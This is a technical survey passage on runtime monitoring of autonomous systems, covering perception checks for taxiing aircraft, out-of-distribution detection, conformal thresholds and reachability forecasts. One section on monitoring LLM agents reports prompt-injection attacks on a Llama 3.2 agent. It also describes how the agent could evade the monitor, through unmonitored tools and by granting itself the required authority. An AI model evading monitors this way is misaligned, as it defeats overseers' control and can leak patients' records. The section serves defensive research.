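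Engineers can also write rules that correct perception would normally satisfy. A pedestrian 20 m ahead should not disappear from the object list for more than half a second unless something blocks the view. If the software expects an object to stay still, that object should not keep moving across the road, as the woman in Tempe did. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues published in 2024, can express rules about all the objects in a scene and their positions in two or three dimensions. But a detector can satisfy all these rules while missing the same child in every frame.

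### Rules over learned representations

Some concepts, such as whether a robot is holding something properly, are hard to define even with a good object list. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) states rules directly over a network's internal representations. A pretrained network called an *encoder* turns each camera image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be close to the embeddings of similar scenes.

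Engineers supply reference images of a concept, such as an object that the robot has not grasped. The monitor measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding and counts the concept as present if that distance is below a threshold. *Embedding temporal logic* combines these checks with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

In one example, the rule is that the robot must never grasp the object, and the distance threshold is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so the rule fails in the frame where the robot grasps the object.

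#### Choosing the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set the threshold, and both require recorded runs with true labels. One maximises the *F1 score*, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms or missed detections and falls as either increases. The other uses *conformal prediction*, which calculates a threshold with a stated error rate from past scores, provided new data resemble the old.

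To set the conformal threshold, engineers record the largest distance in each run among the frames where the concept is truly present. A smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames. With 40 runs and an allowed error rate of 10%, they sort the 40 distances and use the 37th smallest as the threshold. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every frame where it is present.

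A looser threshold makes the monitor more likely to recognise the concept, which is safer if the concept is a hazard, such as being close to an obstacle. But if the rule is that the robot must keep hold of an object, a looser threshold can make the monitor slower to detect that the object has fallen.

#### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 100 runs of a simulated car. With the F1 threshold, the monitor recognised 83% of the frames in which the car had reached its goal, and the conformal threshold raised this to 93%. For frames close to the obstacle, which matter more for safety, the conformal threshold lowered the share recognised from 94% to 92%. About three in ten obstacle detections were false with either threshold.

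The obstacle monitor agreed with the true labels in 96.5% of frames, but the reported error rates imply that the car was close to the obstacle in only about 7% of frames, so a monitor that never detected it would have been right about 93% of the time.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other monitors that use embeddings. It scored only 0.593 when monitoring a sorting task, which was difficult for all three monitors. With the conformal threshold, its average fell to 0.789, which eliminated its advantage.

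Kapoor and colleagues also tested recordings of five real robot tasks from the DROID dataset. Their monitor had an average F1 score of 0.813 and identified the order of the steps correctly in four of the five tasks. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390, but it is small and old, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models. The true labels came from how far the gripper was open, a measurement that ordinary signal temporal logic could have used directly. This was a practical way to get labels, but the method would be most useful for concepts that no simple sensor can measure.

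The one failure in the order of steps came from a task whose steps had similar embeddings. The method's main weakness is that a rule can distinguish two situations only if the encoder does. If developers replace or retrain the encoder, they have to recompute the reference embeddings and set the thresholds again. If the robot's controller uses the same encoder, one misleading representation can cause both a bad action and a missed detection, which is a common-cause failure.

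### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Temporal rules can also constrain an agent that plans missions but doesn't operate the controls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated agents that organise medical evacuations and military supplies. The agents act through software tools, for example to plan a route or share a casualty's record. A sequence of these actions can break a rule even when each action is acceptable by itself.

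One rule allows an aircraft to launch only if the agent has obtained clearance and launch authority recently enough. If the casualty is urgent, the casualty report must also be less than an hour old. Like this rule, all the temporal rules depend only on what has happened so far, so the monitor can reach a definite verdict at every step.

The drawback is that the rules cannot express future obligations, such as a requirement that the casualty reach a surgical facility. For example, the monitor checks the one-hour limit only when an aircraft launches, so an agent that never launches one never breaks the limit. A forward-looking rule with a deadline would catch this failure, but the monitor could not give a verdict until the hour had passed.

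#### Comparison with independent checkers

Kekatos and colleagues checked their temporal monitor against MonPoly, an established program for checking rules of this kind. In 18 simulated evacuation runs, both found violations at the same six points. This is good evidence that the researchers implemented the rules correctly. The comparison does not test whether the rules themselves are right, because the researchers wrote both versions of the rules and gave both programs the same recorded events.

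They also tried DejaVu, which found five of the six. The standard version of DejaVu can express that one event must come before another but not how long before, so they had to remove the time limits from its rules. DejaVu checked the simplified rule correctly but missed the launch that came more than an hour after the casualty report, because that launch had all its clearances and broke only the time limit.

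MonPoly can handle time limits, but one of the study's location rules is harder to express. It forbids opening a chain of data channels that could carry a casualty's record to an unauthorised recipient. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula in MonPoly's logic can express the rule for networks of unlimited size. Engineers could write a longer formula for a network with a known maximum size, but the researchers used a separate monitor for location.

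A single action by the agent can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and moving a record. If the software passes these facts to the monitor as successive events, it distorts the time limits without causing a visible error. The comparison with DejaVu exposed a mistake in how the researchers had assigned times to events, which they corrected before running the reported experiments.

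#### Blocking a language model's actions

The researchers combined the temporal rules with checks on location and on the meaning of text, and blocked any action that failed any of them. The temporal rules alone stopped two of the nine attacks the researchers designed for the evacuation agent. The rules and checks together stopped all nine when the system also blocked suspected violations.

They then let a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, choose the actions, with 12 runs in each condition. Without blocking, the model reached a forbidden state in six runs when they inserted a malicious instruction and in one run when they did not. With blocking, it never reached one. There were too few runs to establish a reliable failure rate, especially for larger models. Blocking also had a drawback, since the system refused an average of 4.6 actions per run even when nobody had inserted a malicious instruction.

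The most useful result came from trying to get around the monitor. Three unmonitored tools could create or copy a casualty's record without triggering the location check, so an agent could use them to break the rule. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a temporal rule required and then release the record. The temporal monitor accepted this authority because it was in the log. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each authority and accepting only those from someone other than the agent.

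## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and perception errors

A monitor that keeps an aircraft within 8 metres of a runway's centreline needs an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position. If a neural network estimates that position incorrectly from a camera image, the aircraft may roll onto the grass without triggering an alarm. Engineers therefore also monitor the perception system.

Several research teams have studied this problem on the same task. A camera on a taxiing aircraft sends images to a network, which estimates the *cross-track error* (the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres) and the *heading error* (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees). A conventional controller steers the aircraft using these estimates.

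### Three approaches to one runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace version that also estimates the cross-track error without the network. It uses GPS velocity, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration, and conventional software that looks for the painted line, and relies on whichever estimate it currently rates most reliable. If the aircraft is too far from the centreline, or would be before it could stop, the system commands it to slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, to help the aircraft resume after a slowdown or halt.

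To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. But Cofer gives no detection or false alarm rates. A network trained badly on purpose is also easier to catch than one that fails once in ten thousand frames.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) used a flight simulator to find where two networks failed, then turned the results into rules for the monitoring tool R2U2. One network, trained only on images from 9 a.m., did best around noon but effectively stopped working after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. The resulting rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., a cutoff half an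 hour after the reported drop.

He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the lens. Of the two networks, the one that performed better overall failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. When the monitor detects dirt in those places, it switches to the other network, which was less sensitive to dirt. Other rules check the image for fog and unusual brightness. He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor was right.

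In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system, and extracted rules that link the values of certain neurons to position errors of more than 1 metre or heading errors of more than 5 degrees. If an image triggers one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another. It aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections.

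Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the check. The researchers sorted headings into three categories and positions into five. Heading accuracy was 76% on the images that passed, compared with 70% on all the images, and position accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 62.4%. The check rejected 1,143 images whose heading had been put in the wrong category, about a third of all such images, and 840 whose heading category was right, about a ninth. Nearly a quarter of the images that passed still had the wrong heading category. The comparison is a little harsh, since an estimate near the edge of a category can count as wrong even if it is off by less than 5 degrees.

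In a mathematical model of the whole aircraft, the check also reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway. The model assumes that each image has a 17.9% probability of failing the check, regardless of whether the previous image failed. Three failures in a row would then have a probability of only 0.6%, but a dirty lens could cause hundreds. The model also assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images, so it doesn't account for unfamiliar conditions such as the afternoon shadow.

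Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024), in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety requirement instead. They replace the network with a simple model of its possible errors, calculate the condition the network's outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, and check the real outputs against it. A related study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), pessimistically assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

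### Confidence and disagreement

A network that sorts images into categories gives each category a score s and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_k))

If "pointing left", "straight" and "pointing right" score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The simplest monitor rejects an image when the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 80%.

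Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It therefore discards evidence about how strongly the image matched anything. The *energy* method keeps this information by using the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which is 2.4 for the low scores and 12.4 for the high ones.

Both methods can fail because training rewards confidence in the right answer on training images but does little to control confidence on other images. If the edge of a shadow looks like a painted line, the network may mistake it for one with 99% confidence. TaxiNet outputs two measurements instead of category scores, so it has no softmax probabilities to check.

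Another option is to train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that start from different random weights, and compare their estimates. On a clear image, five networks might put the aircraft between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the centreline. On a shadowed image, their estimates might range from 2.5 metres left to 3 metres right, and that much disagreement would be a good reason to slow down. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble without training several networks, by running one network several times with different neurons switched off at random.

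But if developers train all five networks on images taken at 9 a.m., all five may follow the same shadow. This would be a common-cause failure, and the networks' agreement would make the wrong answer look reliable.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on networks that plan a car's path from camera images. The monitors had to predict whether the planned path would bring the car within a metre of another road user. For the UniAD planner, dropout had an area under the curve of 64.0%, where 50% is chance. An ensemble of five planners, combined with a handwritten collision rule, reached 81.5%. The paper's own monitor, a small network that reads the planner's internal signals and predicted paths, reached 90.3%. Training a monitor for the specific error that matters worked better than measuring general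 uncertainty, but it requires examples of that error.

### Distance from the training data

Engineers can also measure how unusual an image looks to the network. They run the training images through it, save the activations of a late layer, and calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. For a new image with activations z, the *Mahalanobis distance* from the training data is

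d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a new image differs from the average by 4 on both. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives 4 and 0.8, so the image's distance is √(4² + 0.8²) ≈ 4.1. Nearly all of this comes from the first activation, because a difference of 4 is ordinary for the second.

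A simpler method stores the smallest and largest training value of each activation and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. A few unusual training images can widen the ranges so much that almost no new value falls outside them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore computed the ranges without the training images that the network had misclassified, which in one case were 127 of 50,000. This raised the share of wrong answers that the monitor detected from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

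Like the embedding monitor, these methods cannot detect differences that the network has discarded before the chosen layer, such as the difference between a shadow's edge and a painted line.

*Reconstruction error* avoids this by using a separate network, an *autoencoder*, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on ordinary images, so it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. The score is usually the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels.

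The sum of squared pixel errors can be large for harmless reasons. If a greyscale image of 360 × 200 pixels is slightly darker than usual and the rebuilt image is off by 10 brightness levels everywhere, the error is 72,000 × 10² = 7.2 million. A 20 × 20 patch of dirt over the centreline that is off by 100 levels adds only 400 × 100² = 4 million. A threshold between the two would reject the harmless image and accept the dangerous one. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos suggests multiplying each pixel's error by its importance on an attribution map, so that errors count for more in the pixels that most affect the network's output. This should help detect the dirt if the map is accurate.

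Koutsoukos also tested a detector on airport photographs from Boeing. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown class. The detector combined an autoencoder with a network trained to place ordinary images close to a central point, and it scored each image by its distance from that point. Its area under the curve was about 0.85, a weak result for a hazard as obvious as a person on the tarmac. Given one photograph of a person and one of an aircraft or vehicle, the detector would rate the person as more normal roughly 15% of the time.

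### Contradictions between frames and between sensors

An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 2 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways by about 0.17 metres a second. If the network's estimate jumps from 0.5 to 3.5 metres in a second, at least one of the two values must be wrong. Rules by He and Schumann forbid such jumps, as well as outputs that stay exactly the same for a long time, which may mean the camera or network has frozen. The rules allow brief violations to avoid too many false alarms.

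A network that gradually follows a shadow off the runway breaks neither rule. Detecting this requires an independent measurement, but every sensor has errors. If an inertial sensor misreads sideways acceleration by a constant 0.01 m/s², the resulting position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Cofer's system therefore uses the inertial estimate only when GPS and the line-finding software are both unavailable, and starts it from the best recent position. A position estimate based on GPS velocity drifts more slowly, and the line-finding software can correct it.

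The alarm threshold also has to allow for ordinary noise. If the network and GPS estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4 metres. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound only when the estimates differ by about 4.2 metres, which is more than half of an 8-metre limit on distance from the centreline.

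As with the modules that test one another, a disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. The choice of sensors also matters, because dirt on a shared camera could mislead both the network and the line-finding software but would not affect GPS.

### Turning a score into an alarm

All these detectors produce a number, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. They can again set this threshold with conformal prediction, which researchers call *conformal anomaly detection* when it is used to find unusual inputs.

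Suppose engineers set aside 99 ordinary runway images that they did not use for training, and calculate the reconstruction error of each. These are the calibration scores. They then calculate the score of a new image and count how many calibration scores are at least as high. The *p-value* is

p = (count + 1) / (99 + 1)

If two calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 3/100 = 0.03, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.05, so the image triggers an alarm. At this threshold, an alarm sounds whenever the new score is higher than the fifth-highest calibration score.

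If the new image is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, whatever the shape of the distribution. Koutsoukos gives the p-value as a fraction of the calibration scores, without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. A score above all 99 calibration scores would then have a p-value of zero, even though one ordinary image in 100 scores that high.

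The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With one set of 99 independent images, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. The method also doesn't limit the rate of missed detections. If the autoencoder rebuilds shadows perfectly, a shadowed image gets a low score and a high p-value, so it raises no alarm.

#### Why video is difficult

The guarantee requires the old and new data to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the 100 images is equally probable. An unfamiliar image triggers an alarm by breaking this assumption, but video from ordinary driving or taxiing breaks it too.

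Successive frames are nearly identical, so if a wet patch gives one frame an unusually high score, the next 20 will probably score high too. For the same reason, 99 consecutive calibration frames from one taxi run contain little more information than a few separate photographs. Light and weather also change gradually, so images from the morning may not represent conditions in the afternoon.

Even without these problems, a 5% false alarm rate at 30 frames a second would mean 90 false alarms a minute. Reducing that to one an hour would require a threshold of 1 in 108,000 and at least 107,999 calibration scores.

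Koutsoukos combines the p-values from successive images instead of raising an alarm at each low one. The calculation works like a bet that the images are unusual, and one version multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p) after each image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 1 halves it, so three p-values of 0.01 in a row would multiply it by 125. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is zero, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold.

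In a video, however, related frames can make the stake grow even when every image is ordinary. Koutsoukos limits the calculation to a short sliding window, but acknowledges that the p-values within the window may still not be independent.

A cleaner solution is to calibrate on whole runs, as Kapoor and colleagues did. With 99 separate, ordinary taxi runs, one would take the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of those scores. A new run of the same kind would then have at most a 5% chance of causing any false alarm. The simulated runs by He and Schumann took about three minutes each, so 99 of them would take about five hours. Collecting runs on a real runway would take much longer, because they would have to cover enough different days and weather.

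### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

An alarm for an unfamiliar image does not mean that the network is wrong, and a wrong estimate does not always endanger the aircraft. Each of the three can happen without the other two:

| Event | Example on the runway |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Snow covers the grass for the first time, but the network still estimates the position correctly |
| Wrong output | On an ordinary morning image, the estimate is 2 metres off for a single frame, and the aircraft barely moves before the next frame corrects it |
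| Dangerous outcome | The image is ordinary and the estimate is right, but the steering jams and the aircraft leaves the runway |

Engineers often monitor for unfamiliar inputs because they often lack the correct answers during operation and must use changes in the data as a proxy for errors (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*). Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, called *out-of-distribution detection*, has mostly judged detectors by how well they distinguish one collection of images from another.

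In 2022 Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs was a good substitute for detecting errors. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks, giving 54 scenarios. Some images showed new kinds of object, some showed ordinary objects under altered conditions such as extra brightness, and some contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because the researchers had made the sets, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

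Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, the network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and still classified 80.4% correctly after the researchers noticeably brightened them. Rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

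Six real detectors also ranked differently when researchers scored them on detecting errors rather than unfamiliar images. The images were small and the networks fairly old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how detectors would perform in a current aircraft or car. Detecting unfamiliar images is still a different task from detecting errors, which is a reason to test monitors on the errors they are supposed to catch.

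Perception errors also differ in how much harm they cause. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the car ahead disappear from a simulated vehicle's perception. On the highway, disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to a collision in 27.3% of runs. That is a high rate, but most runs still ended without a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) criticises ordinary accuracy measures for treating every misperception as equally hazardous, and notes that unnecessary interventions make the perception system less available.

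### Recent results in driving and robotics

Xiong and colleagues counted alarms per minute of driving, which is more informative than counting them per frame. They used recorded drives in which the planners proposed paths but did not control the car. An episode began when the planned path for the next three seconds came within a metre of another road user. An alarm counted if it sounded during the episode or in the three seconds before it.

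| False alarms | Episodes detected, across four planners |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 33.6% to 54.0% |
| One every 30 seconds | 70.9% to 83.9% |

Neither setting would be tolerable in a car that braked at every alarm. The planners also performed poorly, beginning a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds. The 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure a more realistic rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

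Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. A version of the monitor that used only the planner's internal signals could identify some of these collisions, but fewer than when the planner had detected the object. In a separate simulation of dangerous situations, braking when the alarm sounded cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

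Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but also misses more hazards. In *EvoEye* (2026), a driving monitor detected only 34.7% of unsafe scenarios when it needed ten consecutive warnings, although this was still better than the monitors it was compared with. Acting on a warning directly tests whether it comes early enough. *Dual Stress* (2026), which monitors a planner rather than perception, reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and 82 were avoided. It did not test braking at other times, so the result may partly reflect the braking itself rather than the timing of the alarm.

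#### Robots that fail consistently

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studied three vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. Its detector uses the model's internal activations to estimate, before each action, whether the robot is already failing. The researchers reviewed the recordings frame by frame to mark when each failure began, but used these labels for only a small share of the training runs.

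On tasks that the detector had not trained on, its area under the curve for individual moments was 90.5% for the model π0 and 85.8% for π0-FAST, but only 63.0% for OpenVLA. The detector was no better than chance at deciding whether a whole OpenVLA run would fail. With the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but some alarms may have come late and been offset in the average by others that came far too early.

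Ma and colleagues first trained their detector on two possible signs that the robot is having difficulty, and added human labels later. One sign is a large difference between successive plans. π0 plans 50 actions, carries out five and then plans again, so most of each new plan covers the same moments as the old one. The other sign is movement that is unusually large or small.

With the clues alone, the detector scored about 31% on π0's new tasks, well below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans are very consistent while it fails. Similarly, the runway network is consistent but wrong when it steadily follows a shadow.

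*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system with two detectors. One flags erratic plans, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Together they catch more failures than either would alone, but they can also raise more false alarms, up to 10% of the time if each has a 5% false alarm rate. The system detects failures only as they happen.

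Ma and colleagues used conformal prediction to set their thresholds from successful runs of three tasks, then tested the detector on seven other tasks. Runs of the new tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so conformal prediction no longer guarantees the stated error rate. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust to such changes.

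### Whether a general detector is possible

Nobody can collect examples of everything an aircraft might encounter, so the ideal detector would learn from ordinary images alone and recognise anything else as unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no learning method can do this for all possible familiar and unfamiliar data. They count a method as successful if it gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it as the number of ordinary examples grows.

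If the same image can occur in both the familiar and the unfamiliar data, no detector can always label it correctly, and a learner trained only on familiar data cannot find the best compromise between false alarms and missed detections.

Detection can remain impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of detectors that meets three conditions:

- its *VC dimension* is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible combination
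- for any given input, at least one detector in the family labels it unfamiliar
- its detectors can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar

Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, the researchers show that the problem is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but the number of possible colour images of TaxiNet's input size has more than 500,000 digits.

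A simplified example shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Suppose that images differ only in brightness, from 0 to 1. In one case, every brightness is familiar. In another, a billion evenly spaced values are familiar and nearly everything between them is unfamiliar. A thousand training images would look much the same in both cases, so a learner would build much the same detector. If it classifies the values in between as familiar, it fails in the second case, and if it classifies them as unfamiliar, it fails in the first.

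The second world is absurd, and that is essentially the reply. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough, even with no limit on the type of detector and no fixed limit on the number of examples. They then show which further restrictions make the task possible:

| What engineers can assume, besides no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
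|---|---|
| Nothing more | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar data lie more than a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| The probability density of either kind of data changes smoothly | Yes |
| Familiar data fill a convex region (one with no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Familiar data fill a convex region and have a probability density | Yes |

With a fixed distance or a smooth density, engineers can also calculate in advance how many examples they need, as long as the familiar data stay within a region of known size. In the brightness example, suppose every unfamiliar value is more than 0.01 from every familiar one. Then no unfamiliar value can lie between the billion familiar values, so the detector can safely accept anything within 0.01 of a training image.

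Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. One example is when there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar data and, for each one, a single detector can handle all the unfamiliar data that might accompany it. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect one to work everywhere.

For the aircraft, this supports a narrow operational domain, such as one dry runway in the morning. Even then, the number of examples can be enormous. TaxiNet's last hidden layer has ten neurons, and dividing the range of each into ten parts gives ten billion combinations, although ordinary images may produce only a small fraction of them.

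A narrow domain limits the range of familiar images, but not of unfamiliar ones. The proof for separated data requires unfamiliar images to be at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. A person standing at the far end of the runway changes only a few pixels, so that image may be too close to a familiar one. Engineers therefore have to check whether images of the hazards they care about differ enough for the detector to flag them.

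## Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor can detect a danger correctly but too late to prevent harm. A car that needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s covers that distance in 1.25 seconds at constant speed, so its monitor has to predict at least 1.25 seconds ahead, plus the time the monitor takes to compute and the brakes take to respond.

A barrier function has a forecast built in, but engineers have to derive the function in advance, which is difficult for a car surrounded by other moving cars. Alternatively, the system can calculate a forecast during operation.

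### Computing every reachable state

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system could enter within a chosen time, called the horizon. Suppose a car is travelling at between 14 and 16 m/s, and its sensors give its position to within half a metre. One second later, it will be between 13.5 and 16.5 m ahead of its measured position. An obstacle 17 m ahead is out of reach within that second. An obstacle 16 m ahead triggers an alarm, although the car may travel only 14 m.

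Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a monitor that predicts violations for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, it takes the primary controller's latest steering and throttle command and calculates where that command could take the car over the next second. The calculation also uses a model of the car's motion, bounds on the model's errors, the positions of walls and obstacles, and the positions and velocities of the other cars, which it assumes will hold their course.

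The monitor covers the car's possible paths with ten boxes. If time remains, it repeats the calculation with 20 smaller boxes, then 40, and so on. Each set of boxes contains all the possible paths, but smaller boxes include less space outside those paths, which removes some false alarms. If a box still overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller takes over.

If the model and its bounds are right, a clear result proves that the car can't hit anything in the next second while it holds that command. The proof doesn't cover anything after that second, or the backup controller, which Musau and colleagues did not verify.

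They allowed 25 milliseconds for each calculation. On the car's small computer, calculations took about 10 milliseconds on average, and at most 0.03% of them overran. However, the real track was narrow, and the calculation tends to finish sooner when the car is close to a wall, so it might take longer on an open track.

They also raced three primary controllers in simulation, in 12 settings with five one-minute runs each. Adding up their results gives:

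| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, controller alone | Runs with a collision, monitor and backup added |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the neural network a great deal but made the gap-following controller worse. All ten of that controller's collisions came in two slow settings where it had never crashed without the monitor. The backup drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and the opponents at 0.5 m/s, so the opponents may have run into it from behind, and a bad response like this can undo the benefit of a good forecast.

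In later runs, Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions by using a much longer horizon, but the backup then drove far more of the time. The backup also drove more when they allowed for errors in the model's parameters. When they allowed for errors of 25%, the total area of the boxes grew more than sixfold and the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 56%. With errors of 45%, and a car that also had to estimate its own position, the network drove less than 2% of the time.

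### Putting an error band around a forecast

Reachability analysis allows for the worst case, however unlikely. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) instead predicts how a run will continue and uses conformal calibration to determine how wrong the prediction might be. The goal is to estimate the rule's robustness score, which measures how far the run is from breaking the rule. Engineers need a forecasting program and recorded runs that they did not use to train it, but they don't need bounds on every physical disturbance.

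An aircraft that must stay within 8 m of a runway's centreline can be scored as 8 m minus its distance from the line. Engineers forecast the lowest score in each of 99 recorded runs and record how much too high each forecast was. They then subtract the 95th smallest of these errors from every new forecast. In a new run of the same kind, the true lowest score has at least a 95% chance of being at or above the adjusted forecast. This guarantee covers one forecast at a fixed point in the run, and a monitor that makes a new forecast every second has many more chances to be wrong.

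The error grows with the horizon. An unexpected sideways acceleration, for example, shifts the aircraft in proportion to the square of the time. In this made-up example, the forecast is that the aircraft will stay 2 m from the centreline, which gives a score of 6 m:

| Horizon | Forecast score | Allowance for error | Lowest likely score | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6 m | 1 m | 5 m | No |
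| 4 seconds | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m | No |
| 6 seconds | 6 m | 9 m | −3 m | Yes |

With a six-second horizon, the monitor would warn constantly, even when the forecast put the aircraft exactly on the centreline, because 8 − 9 is negative. A four-second horizon is usable if the aircraft can stop or correct its course in that time. If it can't, engineers need a better forecaster, a slower aircraft or a higher tolerance for error.

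The calibration data also has to match the conditions of use. For example, runs from dry days are of little use for predicting how far an aircraft will slide on a wet runway. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) address this problem.

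Another remedy is to reweight the calibration data. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the related task of learning temporal rules from recorded runs. If 10% of the calibration runs were wet but 40% of runs in deployment are, each wet calibration run gets a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of 2/3. Reweighting can't help if none of the calibration runs were wet.

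### Estimating the chance of danger

A *hidden Markov model* describes a situation as a set of states that the monitor cannot observe directly. It gives the probability of moving from each state to another and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway. A camera reports the vehicles' positions with some error. From a sequence of these reports, the monitor estimates where the vehicles are and the probability of a collision within the horizon.

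An ordinary model uses a single number for each probability, which may be badly wrong if the training data contained few examples. Skurka and colleagues use a range instead. Suppose that, based on the reports, there is an 80% chance that a truck is parked and a 20% chance that it is heading for the runway. In the model, the chance of a conflict is 1–5% for a parked truck and 40–60% for a moving one. The monitor uses the highest figures, so the risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. With the lowest figures, it would be 8.8%.

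Engineers must list the states and the possible moves between them, and a simulator provides runs with the true states recorded. Each probability range starts at nearly 0 to 1 and narrows as data accumulate. The learning procedure collects extra runs around situations where the estimated risk still has a wide range, rather than those it already models well.

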